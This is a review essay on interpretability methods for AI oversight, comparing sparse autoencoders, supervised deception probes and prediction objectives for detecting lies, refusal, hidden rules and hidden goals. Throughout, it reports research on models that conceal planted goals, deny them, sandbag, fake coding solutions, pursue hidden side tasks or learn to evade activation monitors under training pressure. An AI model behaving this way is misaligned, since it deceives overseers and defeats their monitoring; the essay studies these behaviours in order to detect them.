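| Denying knowledge of the user's gender | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Choosing wrong answers on hazardous topics | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
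| Denying hazardous knowledge | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.76 |

The scores are AUCs. The similar results for probes trained on other lies are weak evidence about SAEs, because three of the four pairs are near or below chance. A score of 0.35 means the probe tended to rate lies as more honest than true replies. The last two columns are more informative. When a probe could detect the lies from the activations, a probe could also detect them from the SAE features, with an AUC at most 0.03 lower.

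This fits the Google DeepMind result, where rebuilding the activations also reduced performance very little on familiar examples. The SAE seems to have kept most of what a probe can use to detect these lies. But a classifier that uses 131,072 features does not give an overseer a single variable for lying. The poor transfer between kinds of lie also suggests that Gemma may have no such variable, or at least none that these probes found.

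### Refusal and the text an SAE learns from

Refusal is easier to study than deception because researchers can find its direction in a model's activations without an SAE. They subtract the average activation on harmless instructions from the average on harmful ones. Removing the resulting direction makes the model comply with harmful requests, so the direction must be present in the model and affect its behaviour.

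*SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, published in 2024, tested whether SAEs could represent this direction in Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat. The researchers trained two SAEs of the same size on the same layer, one using the Pile, a large collection of mostly web text, and the other using real conversations with chatbots. On chat data, the web SAE explained 75% of the variance in the activations and the chat SAE explained 81%.

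The two SAEs differed much more in how many features they needed to represent the refusal direction. The web SAE needed more than 32 to represent it better than the chat SAE did with one. The chat SAE's most relevant feature was active at the end of harmful requests, just before a refusal. The corresponding web SAE features were active at the end of the assistant's replies, or on line breaks in text about chemistry. Removing the direction of the chat SAE's best refusal feature made the model comply with harmful requests slightly more often than removing the refusal direction itself did.

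The web SAE had a feature for mentions of harm, which responded to words such as "bomb", but no clean feature for a harmful request. The researchers attribute this to web pages often mentioning harm but seldom containing harmful instructions. An SAE trained on chat data using the base version of Qwen, which had no chat training, represented refusal better than one trained on web text using the chat version, so the choice of text mattered more than the choice of model. A model trained to predict activations on the same web pages would also have few harmful requests to learn from.

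These results come from one very small model and an early SAE design, with one SAE per dataset. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) studied refusal in the larger Gemma 2 2B, using a top-k SAE trained on the base model. They selected the features that responded most strongly to harmful instructions in the chat model and combined them to approximate the refusal direction. The cosine similarity between the combined features and the refusal direction was 0.10 with one feature, 0.30 with eight and 0.51 with 64, where 1 is a perfect match.

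At a similarity of 0.51, the combination leaves about three quarters of the direction's squared length unexplained. Yet removing the combination from the activations worked about as well as removing the true direction, and cut the share of safe replies to harmful requests from 100% to about 10%. Adding it made the model refuse about half of harmless requests. The web-trained SAE had therefore kept much of what mattered for refusal, but split it among dozens of features.

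Galichin and colleagues also found that the chat and base models had only 5 of 64 features in common among those most active on harmful requests. They conclude that chat training caused existing features to activate in new situations. If so, a label that was accurate for the base model may be wrong after further training, even though the feature's direction hasn't changed.

Splitting may be a general tendency of SAEs. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, studied how GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to". They used labels to build one feature for each name in each role. For example, the feature for Mary as the recipient was the average activation on sentences where she was the recipient, minus the overall average. Features from SAEs trained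 specifically on such sentences sometimes controlled the model about as well as the features built from labels. But SAEs tended to divide what looked like a single concept into many features, and to learn features with large activations more readily than others.

Part of the difficulty may be that refusal involves several directions. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that different categories of refusal have different directions, although steering along any of them increases refusals in much the same way. An SAE that uses several features for refusal might therefore describe the model more accurately than a researcher who looks for one.

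### Hidden rules

Overseers also want to know which facts a model bases its decisions on, especially when it doesn't disclose them. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) tests this using 720 versions of Gemma 2 2B trained to follow hidden rules. Each model received a description with ten fields and answered yes or no, following a rule that used one to four of those fields. In one scenario, the question was whether to violate a safety policy, and the fields included the level of oversight, whether logging was on, and the estimated risk. A model's rule might be to violate the policy when oversight is low, logging is off and the risk is above 70.

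One third of the models learned to explain their rule truthfully, one third learned to give a false explanation based on other fields, and one third weren't trained to explain it. Another language model then saw ten answers from one of these models, and the output of at most one tool, and tried to predict that model's other answers. The table gives the percentage it predicted correctly, with 90% confidence intervals of about ±2 percentage points.

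| Information added to the ten answers | No training in explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| SAE features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing with transcoders | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

Gradients measure how much a small change in each field would change the answer, and relevance patching also scores each field's contribution. Both methods use the model's own computation, as the Jacobian lens does. SAE features and circuit tracing provided no gain. Circuit tracing is one of the few tests here of a predictive objective, because it uses transcoders.

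Zhong and colleagues kept only models that followed the rule at least 95% of the time, so the rule was in each model. But a feature list could be complete and correctly labelled and still not reveal the rule, because a feature for "logging is off" should be active whenever logging is off, whether or not the model's decision depends on logging. An analysis of one scenario supports this explanation. SAE scores varied from field to field but barely depended on whether the rule used the field, and they identified the relevant fields no better than chance. Gradients and relevance patching identified those fields with AUCs above 0.79.

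Poor feature labels may have contributed to the failure. In that analysis, an SAE's score for a field came from features whose descriptions mentioned the field, so a relevant feature would not have counted if its description left the field out. The transcoders and SAEs were also trained on a version of Gemma without the hidden rules. The result is therefore stronger evidence against these tools as currently used than against reconstruction or prediction themselves.

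### Hidden goals and the people who search for them

SAEs have had some success in audits, where investigators do not know in advance what they are looking for. In 2025, Samuel Marks and others at Anthropic trained a model to exploit errors in reward models and to conceal this aim, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three succeeded, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Their methods included SAEs, attacks on the model's behaviour and searches of its training data, so the outcome doesn't measure how much the SAEs contributed.

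Sheshadri and colleagues designed a larger, repeatable test. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a preference for Russia's interests or a habit of faking solutions to impossible coding problems. Some models learned the behaviour from examples and others from invented documents describing it. All of them learned not to confess. An AI investigator could chat with the model and use one additional tool, and it succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right.

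The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs with chat alone and in 58.0% with the best tool. That tool had another model write many openings for the subject model to continue as plain text, and it did not use activations. SAE features gave little benefit overall but clearly helped with one behaviour. In a model that had learned from documents to be sceptical of AI regulation, the investigator found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with SAE features. Features for AI governance and for criticism of government had prompted the investigator to ask about AI policy.

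An activation oracle did better on the same model, with 14 successes in 16 runs. This is a rare direct comparison between a reconstruction objective and a partly predictive one. But the oracle was also trained to answer questions and read a different layer, so prediction may not explain the difference. Two tools that worked only through text succeeded in 15 runs.

The study also adds a fifth explanation for a miss, which is that the investigator fails to use evidence the tool reveals. For the model that faked coding solutions, the SAE showed a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. This was closely related to the hidden behaviour, but the investigator then asked general questions about puzzles and code and never worked out what the model was doing. A tool that produces sentences may be easier to use, and natural language autoencoders, which also learn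 by reconstruction, helped auditors in the game described earlier.

Peng, Movva and colleagues, in *Position* (2026), try to reconcile the mixed results by arguing that SAEs may be less effective for acting on known concepts but are especially good at discovering unknown ones. The harmful-intent study fits this account. While preparing its data, the Google DeepMind team noticed that an SAE feature for question marks separated harmful from harmless prompts, because only the harmless set contained questions. They corrected the data before training, which also helped the linear probe that later beat the SAE.

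But the distinction explains only some of the results. Kantamneni and colleagues found flaws in datasets about as well with simpler methods as with SAEs. The investigators in *AuditBench* didn't know what they were looking for, yet SAE features usually didn't help them.

### When the search finds nothing

Finding no signs of deception among a model's features does not show that the model has no deception mechanism. Barez and colleagues discuss this as the proxy fidelity problem. SAEs and cross-layer transcoders give researchers a simplified copy, or proxy, of the model's internal activity. Two networks can produce the same output by different methods, so a proxy can match the model's behaviour without sharing its mechanisms. A search of the proxy can therefore miss a deception mechanism in the model or find one that the model lacks.

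The experiments above show that this argument matters in practice. The web-trained SAE for Qwen explained 75% of the variance in chat activations but had no clean feature for refusal. A second training run might also have given a different answer, since *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* reports that only 30% of features recurred between runs of a large SAE on Llama 3 8B. Results can also depend on the layer. In Mistral Small 3.1, Moustafa and colleagues' linear probe for wrong answers on hazardous topics had an AUC of 0.64 about a fifth of the way through the network, but only 0.31 two thirds of the way through.

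A null result is some evidence that a property is absent, and it is stronger evidence the more often the method finds the property when it is present. Across all their tools, Sheshadri and colleagues' investigator succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. Suppose one model in ten has a hidden goal and an audit never raises a false alarm. If the audit finds nothing, the chance that the model has a hidden goal falls from 10% to about 5% at the higher success rate, but only to about 8% at the lower one.

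Researchers can improve on this by testing the proxy itself. Barez and colleagues suggest comparing it with the model using interchange interventions. They also propose deriving a limit on how much the two computations could differ for a given reconstruction error, but no such limit exists yet. With labelled examples, a probe on the full activations can reveal information that the proxy dropped, as it did for harmful intent.

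An overseer has no labelled examples of an unknown goal, so they have to estimate the method's success rate from models with planted flaws. That estimate may be too high for goals a model picks up during ordinary training, because narrow training may make planted flaws easier to find, as Sheshadri and colleagues also caution.

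## Objectives that aim at the overseer's variable directly

An overseer who can name a variable and measure it at least sometimes can include it in the training objective instead of relying on a general objective to keep it. Neuroscientists faced this problem before interpretability researchers did. They record many brain signals at once but often care about only one thing those signals drive, such as arm movement.

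### Fitting behaviour first

The activity behind a particular behaviour often makes up a minority of the variance in a recording. A method that looks for the variables that best predict the next moment of neural activity can therefore fill its limited space with activity about something else. In 2021 Omid Sani, Maryam Shanechi and others published a remedy called preferential subspace identification, or PSID. Shanechi Lab's *(I)PSID*, the code repository for the method, describes it as learning a model of one signal while giving priority to the dynamics that are relevant to another. It works in two stages:

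1. It regresses future behaviour on past neural activity, and keeps the few combinations of past activity that predict the behaviour best. These become the model's first states.
2. It takes the future neural activity that those states leave unexplained, regresses that on past activity too, and uses any remaining states for it. Researchers can skip this stage.

Least squares then supplies the rest of the model, including how the states change over time. *Machine Learning Methods for Studying Latent Neural Activity Dynamics* (2026) gives the projection in the first stage as

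$$\hat z_f = z_f\,y_p^\top\,(y_p\,y_p^\top)^{-1}\,y_p$$

where $y_p$ is past neural activity and $z_f$ is future behaviour. This is ordinary linear regression, so PSID still has a predictive objective, but with a target that someone has chosen. Once trained, the model needs only neural activity as input.

In the topic and intent example, suppose the overseer has a label for the intent behind each passage. Regressing the next passage's label on the current topic and intent gives topic a weight of 0 and intent a weight of 0.30, so a tool with room for one state keeps intent, whereas a tool that predicts activations keeps topic. But the regression keeps whatever predicts the label, so if the labelled cases of sabotage mostly concerned login code, it could keep that topic as well.

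A later version also separates dynamics that arise within the brain from those driven by outside input. When a monkey follows a target that moves up and down once a second, its neural activity will show a one-second rhythm that comes from the target's motion. Vahidi, Sani and Shanechi (2024), in *Modeling and dissociation of intrinsic and input-driven neural population dynamics underlying behavior*, added the measured input to both stages. They tested the new method on a simulated brain with four states, two of which drove behaviour, and measured how accurately it recovered the dynamics of those two. Its normalised error was 0.00083, compared with between 0.75 and 1.1 for three methods that ignored the input, the behaviour or both. In recordings from three monkeys doing two tasks, the dynamics behind the behaviour were largely similar across animals and tasks, but the overall dynamics were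 not.

When an activation oracle answers from text recovered from the activations, the error is much like mistaking the screen's rhythm for the brain's own rhythm. A similar remedy would be to subtract whatever the transcript alone predicts before fitting the overseer's label.

Sani, Pesaran and Shanechi (2024), in *Dissociative and prioritized modeling of behaviorally relevant neural dynamics*, extended the idea to recurrent neural networks. They compared a behaviour-first network with a baseline of the same kind trained only to predict neural activity, using data from four monkeys that were reaching, grasping or moving their eyes. Both networks had the smallest number of states at which the behaviour-first network came within 5% of its best accuracy. At that size, the baseline decoded the movements much less accurately. In larger models, they gave the first 16 states to behaviour and the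 rest to the remaining neural activity. These models predicted neural activity at least as well as the baseline.

The method also worked with few labels, learning accurate models after the researchers randomly discarded up to 90% of the behaviour samples. In a simulation of mood decoding, it needed only one survey a day to beat a baseline that had continuous mood data. This is only limited reassurance for overseers, because correct labels for deception are missing for the lies that nobody caught, not at random.

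### Accuracy where decisions depend on it

Researchers in reinforcement learning have a related problem. Some agents plan with a learned world model, which predicts what will follow each possible action. Developers usually train this model to predict the next state as accurately as possible, hoping that better predictions will lead to better decisions.

Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020), in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether world models that predict better also earn more reward. They used two simulated tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and making a cheetah-like figure run, and trained 1,000 models for the cart and 2,400 for the cheetah. On recordings of expert performance, models that predicted better tended to earn more reward, with many exceptions. On data that covered the whole range of possible states, prediction accuracy and reward had no clear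 relationship.

They then deliberately worsened a good cart model that had earned a reward of 176. They adjusted only its last layer, about 1% of its parameters, which cut the reward to 98 while slightly improving the model's predictive score. The two versions' plans looked alike except around one moment. An interpretability tool could fail in the same way, by predicting an agent's activations well everywhere except at the step where the agent decides to sabotage something.

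One response is to ask less of the world model. Grimm (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, argued that an agent with limited capacity should build a model that is right about whatever affects its plans. Planning relies on the Bellman update, which estimates how good a state $s$ is from the immediate reward and the value of the states that may follow:

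$$(\mathcal{T}_\pi v)(s)=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[\,r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[v(s')]\,\big]$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent's policy, $r$ is the reward, $v$ assigns a value to each state, and $\gamma$ discounts the future. A model is value equivalent to the real environment if it gives the same updates for every policy and value function in a chosen set. Such a model can ignore aspects of the environment unrelated to the task (*Proper Value Equivalence*, 2021).

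A model can also give the right expected value while predicting the wrong states. Suppose an action leads to state A or state B with equal probability, and the value function $v$ assigns 10 to A, 0 to B and 5 to a third state C. The expected value is 5. A model that always predicts C also gives 5, so it passes for $v$ although all its predictions are wrong. A second function that assigns 1 to A and 0 to every other state reveals the error, because the true expectation is 0.5 and the model's is 0. A monitoring tool that only has to raise the right number of alarms could pass in the same way while describing the agent wrongly. Requiring correct answers to more questions rules out more of these errors, but uses more capacity.

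Lambert and colleagues tried a simpler fix, giving training examples less weight in the loss the farther they were from the best known path. This helped when data were scarce but made the results more variable with larger datasets. It also requires knowing the best path in advance.

A version for oversight could weight both the situation and the kind of error:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\omega(s)\sum_j c_j\,(v_j-\hat v_j)^2\Big]$$

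The $v_j$ are the variables to predict, such as topic and intent, and the $\hat v_j$ are the tool's predictions. $c_j$ is the harm that an error about variable $j$ does to the overseer, and $\omega(s)$ is how much is at stake in situation $s$. With every weight at 1, this is an ordinary predictive objective, which keeps topic in the Gaussian example. It keeps intent instead once the $c$ for intent is more than about 10 times the $c$ for topic.

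To set $c$ for intent, the overseer must already know which part of an activation represents intent, and finding that out normally takes labels. Setting $\omega$ only requires knowing which situations are dangerous, such as the moments before an agent deletes files or sends a message. Suppose these situations make up one token in 1,000, and a rare variable acts only there. Giving those tokens a weight of 100 makes the variable count about 90 times as much relative to the average loss. That could be enough for the variable to get a feature even if no one has named it.

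### Supervised probes for deception

A supervised probe is trained only to predict the label, with no objective for reconstruction or general prediction. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained probes on knowing falsehoods, and on AI agents these probes now do slightly better than language models that read the agent's actions. To check an agent's latest step, they add a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?", fill in "No." and then "Yes." as the answer, and compare the probe's scores for the two. Some of the agents had instructions to carry out a hidden side task.

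| Test | Best probe | Best text monitor |
|---|---|---|
| SHADE-Arena, 700 runs | 0.987 | 0.977 |
| BashArena, 3,140 runs | 0.980 | 0.976 |

The scores are AUCs. The probes use far less compute than the text monitors, but they also had an advantage in the comparison, because the monitors did not see the agent's system prompt or reasoning, and its activations can carry traces of both. A probe that only detected secret instructions would still have done badly, because the researchers counted the steps before an agent began its side task as innocent. The wording of the question also mattered. On the long BashArena runs, the researchers had to ask specifically about "a hidden side task" to avoid false alarms, so the overseer has to know roughly what to ask about.

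In a harder test, two model organisms denied having the same hidden goal, but only one was lying. Their text gave no way to tell which, yet the probe separated them with an AUC of 0.995. Because the two models were trained separately, the probe may have detected differences unrelated to lying. In another test, though, probes distinguished a model's real hidden goal from other goals with an AUC of up to 0.997. These are the best results so far on a variable close to the one the overseer needs.

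### Learning the scenario instead of the property

Probes trained on narrower data often learn to detect the scenario in which the labelled lies occurred. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained linear probes on activations from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as it played deceptive roles, then tested them on reports about insider trading and on sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. To find out what went wrong, they reduced the activations to 100 principal components, the directions along which the role-play activations varied most, and trained more probes on subsets of these components.

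| What the probe learned from | Insider trading reports | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play, full activations | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Role-play, 19 components chosen by description | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Role-play, components chosen with test labels | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| The test scenario itself, all 100 components | 0.936 | 0.869 |

The last row shows that the activations contained the information. The probe trained on full activations had weighted the wrong directions, and the components it relied on most transferred no better than the activations as a whole. For the second row, a language model read examples at both extremes of each component, described the contrast, and judged whether it would carry over to other settings. Selecting components this way used no labels from the test scenarios and closed 78% of the gap for insider trading, but only 25% for sandbagging. Readable descriptions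 of internal variables can therefore improve a probe, even though SAE features on their own have usually done worse than probes. The experiment used one model and one source of training data, and did not intervene on the components.

Instructed lies are a common source of labels because researchers can produce them on demand. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compared them with lies that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct told when the scenario gave it an incentive but no instruction to lie. The directions for instructed and spontaneous lies had a cosine similarity of 0.52 for fabrications and 0.44 for omissions, where chance is about 0.01. A probe trained on spontaneous lies classified instructed ones with 98% balanced accuracy. Probes trained on instructed lies classified spontaneous ones with at most 89%, compared with 93% for a probe trained on spontaneous lies.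 Training on instructed lies worked much worse for identifying the kind of lie, with only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of omissions recognised.

Luikham also found that detecting lies and controlling them worked best at different positions. Directions taken from just before the model began its reply were the most effective for steering, but a probe trained on spontaneous lies was barely better than chance there. Adding the direction for instructed lies from that position raised the average fabrication score on spontaneous prompts from 6 to 85 out of 100. An overseer may therefore need different variables to detect lies and to prevent them.

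Transfer can even reverse, as it did when Moustafa and colleagues tested probes on Gemma's denials of hazardous knowledge. The reversal was stronger on Mistral Small 3.1, where most of the probes trained on other kinds of lies had AUCs between 0.12 and 0.19, while probes trained on the same kind of lie reached 0.94 or more. An overseer could reverse the faulty probes' scores, but would not know to do so without labels.

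Researchers disagree about whether to respond with broader training data or narrower probes. Moustafa and colleagues found that mixing fabrications, omissions and exaggerations never gave the best result, but their probes trained on only about 1,000 examples. Hollinsworth and colleagues used far more transcripts and larger probes, and found that detection of hidden side tasks improved as the data grew. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) argues for separate probes aimed at named types of deceptive intent. In its experiments, the system prompt used to contrast honesty with dishonesty explained 70.6% of the variation in probe performance, while the choice of training data explained only 2.5%. This suggests that defining the threat matters more than collecting facts to lie about. However, using separate probes also ties detection more closely to threats already defined.

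### Training the subject model to be easier to read

Developers can also change the subject model instead of the tool. In a 2026 experiment, small transformers moved around a grid and saw only nearby walls and their own moves, so they had to work out their position from the history. One network learned only to predict the next token. Others also learned to predict either several future tokens at once or their own next internal state. The experimenter then froze each network and trained a linear probe to read its exact position.

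The probe scored about 0.71 on the ordinary network and about 0.95 on the networks trained to predict ahead. A strong non-linear probe could not recover the missing information from the ordinary network either, so predicting ahead had added information, not just made existing information easier to extract. The gap widened in networks four times larger. All the predict-ahead objectives did about equally well. Training the network to predict its own internal state produced a much more compressed representation, but this did not reduce the resources needed for monitoring or make it more robust.

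This fits the theory of prediction, in which a longer target strengthens the training pressure on a network to keep facts that don't affect the next token. It suits an overseer who wants to know whether the user revoked a permission earlier, or whether an instruction came from the user or from a web page. A monitor could read such a fact before an agent acts and block the action if necessary. These facts are also easy to label because they can be checked against the conversation.

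For deception and hidden goals, training a model to predict its later output could make the underlying plan more readable, but only if the plan already shaped that output during training. The prediction objective does not reward exposing a plan that the model has an incentive to conceal. The grid-world networks had nothing to conceal, and nobody has yet shown that the benefit carries over to large models that use tools.

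### When the readout becomes a training signal

Every readout becomes less trustworthy if developers reward a model for satisfying it. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier work in which models learned to evade monitors of their activations when training penalised the monitor's score but preserved the behaviour. Using a deception probe in reinforcement learning can also teach models to obscure what they are doing. A large enough penalty from the probe, or a tight enough limit on how far the model could drift from its starting point, prevented this.

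Their own experiments used the probe less directly. A linear probe flagged replies that looked deceptive, and a careful labeller judged those, while a cheap labeller judged the rest. In the simulation, the cheap labeller preferred lies that the probe had missed. An unflagged lie scored 2, a truthful reply 1 and a flagged lie −1, and the chance of choosing one reply over another was

$$P(a\succ b)=\frac{e^{R_a}}{e^{R_a}+e^{R_b}}$$

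An unflagged lie was chosen over the truth 73% of the time, and a flagged lie 12% of the time. These choices trained a reward model, which then trained the subject model.

The probe's threshold was low enough to catch 99% of lies in the original data. After training, undetected lies still made up 34% of replies from a Llama model with 1 billion parameters and 14% of replies from one with 405 billion. The probe therefore caught at most 86% of the largest model's lies. Training had probably favoured the kinds of lie that the probe missed. A probe retrained on the model's new activations missed about as many, so outdated activations don't explain the result. The trend with size is encouraging, but when the probe's training data came from a different setting, false alarms could rise to impractical levels.

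The approaches compare as follows. The last column is partly a forecast, because only the probes have had direct tests of this kind.

| Approach | Labels it needs | Could it reveal a problem nobody has named? | If developers train the model against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| General prediction or reconstruction | None to train, some to check the features | Yes, if the problem earns a feature and someone recognises it | Features may stop meaning what their labels say |
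| Behaviour first, then the rest | Measurements of the chosen behaviour, even occasional ones | Only in the states left over for other activity | The states fitted to behaviour are as exposed as a probe |
| Weighted prediction | A list of dangerous situations, or labels for the variable | Yes, if the weights pick out situations and not variables | The problem may move to situations with low weight |
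| Supervised probe | Many labelled examples of each kind of deception | Seldom, beyond lies similar to the labelled ones | Models can learn to evade it |
| Predict-ahead training with a probe | Exact labels for the fact to be read | No, because the probe reads a chosen fact | Facts that the task requires should be hardest to hide |

The reason for the last entry is that a model can't discard a fact it needs. An agent that must respect a revoked permission has to represent the revocation somewhere, although training could move that representation to where the probe can't detect it. The representation of a lie isn't protected in this way, because the model can often do its task without lying.

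An overseer can reduce the risk by keeping one readout out of training and using it only to check the others. Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Act*, give some reason to think this could work. They repeatedly found a direction that separated deceptive from honest arguments, removed it and searched again, recovering from 20 directions in a small Qwen model to nearly 100 in larger models. Training against one direction might therefore leave many of the others intact. But if several of them depend on the same computation, a model that learns to change that computation would defeat the reserved readout as well.
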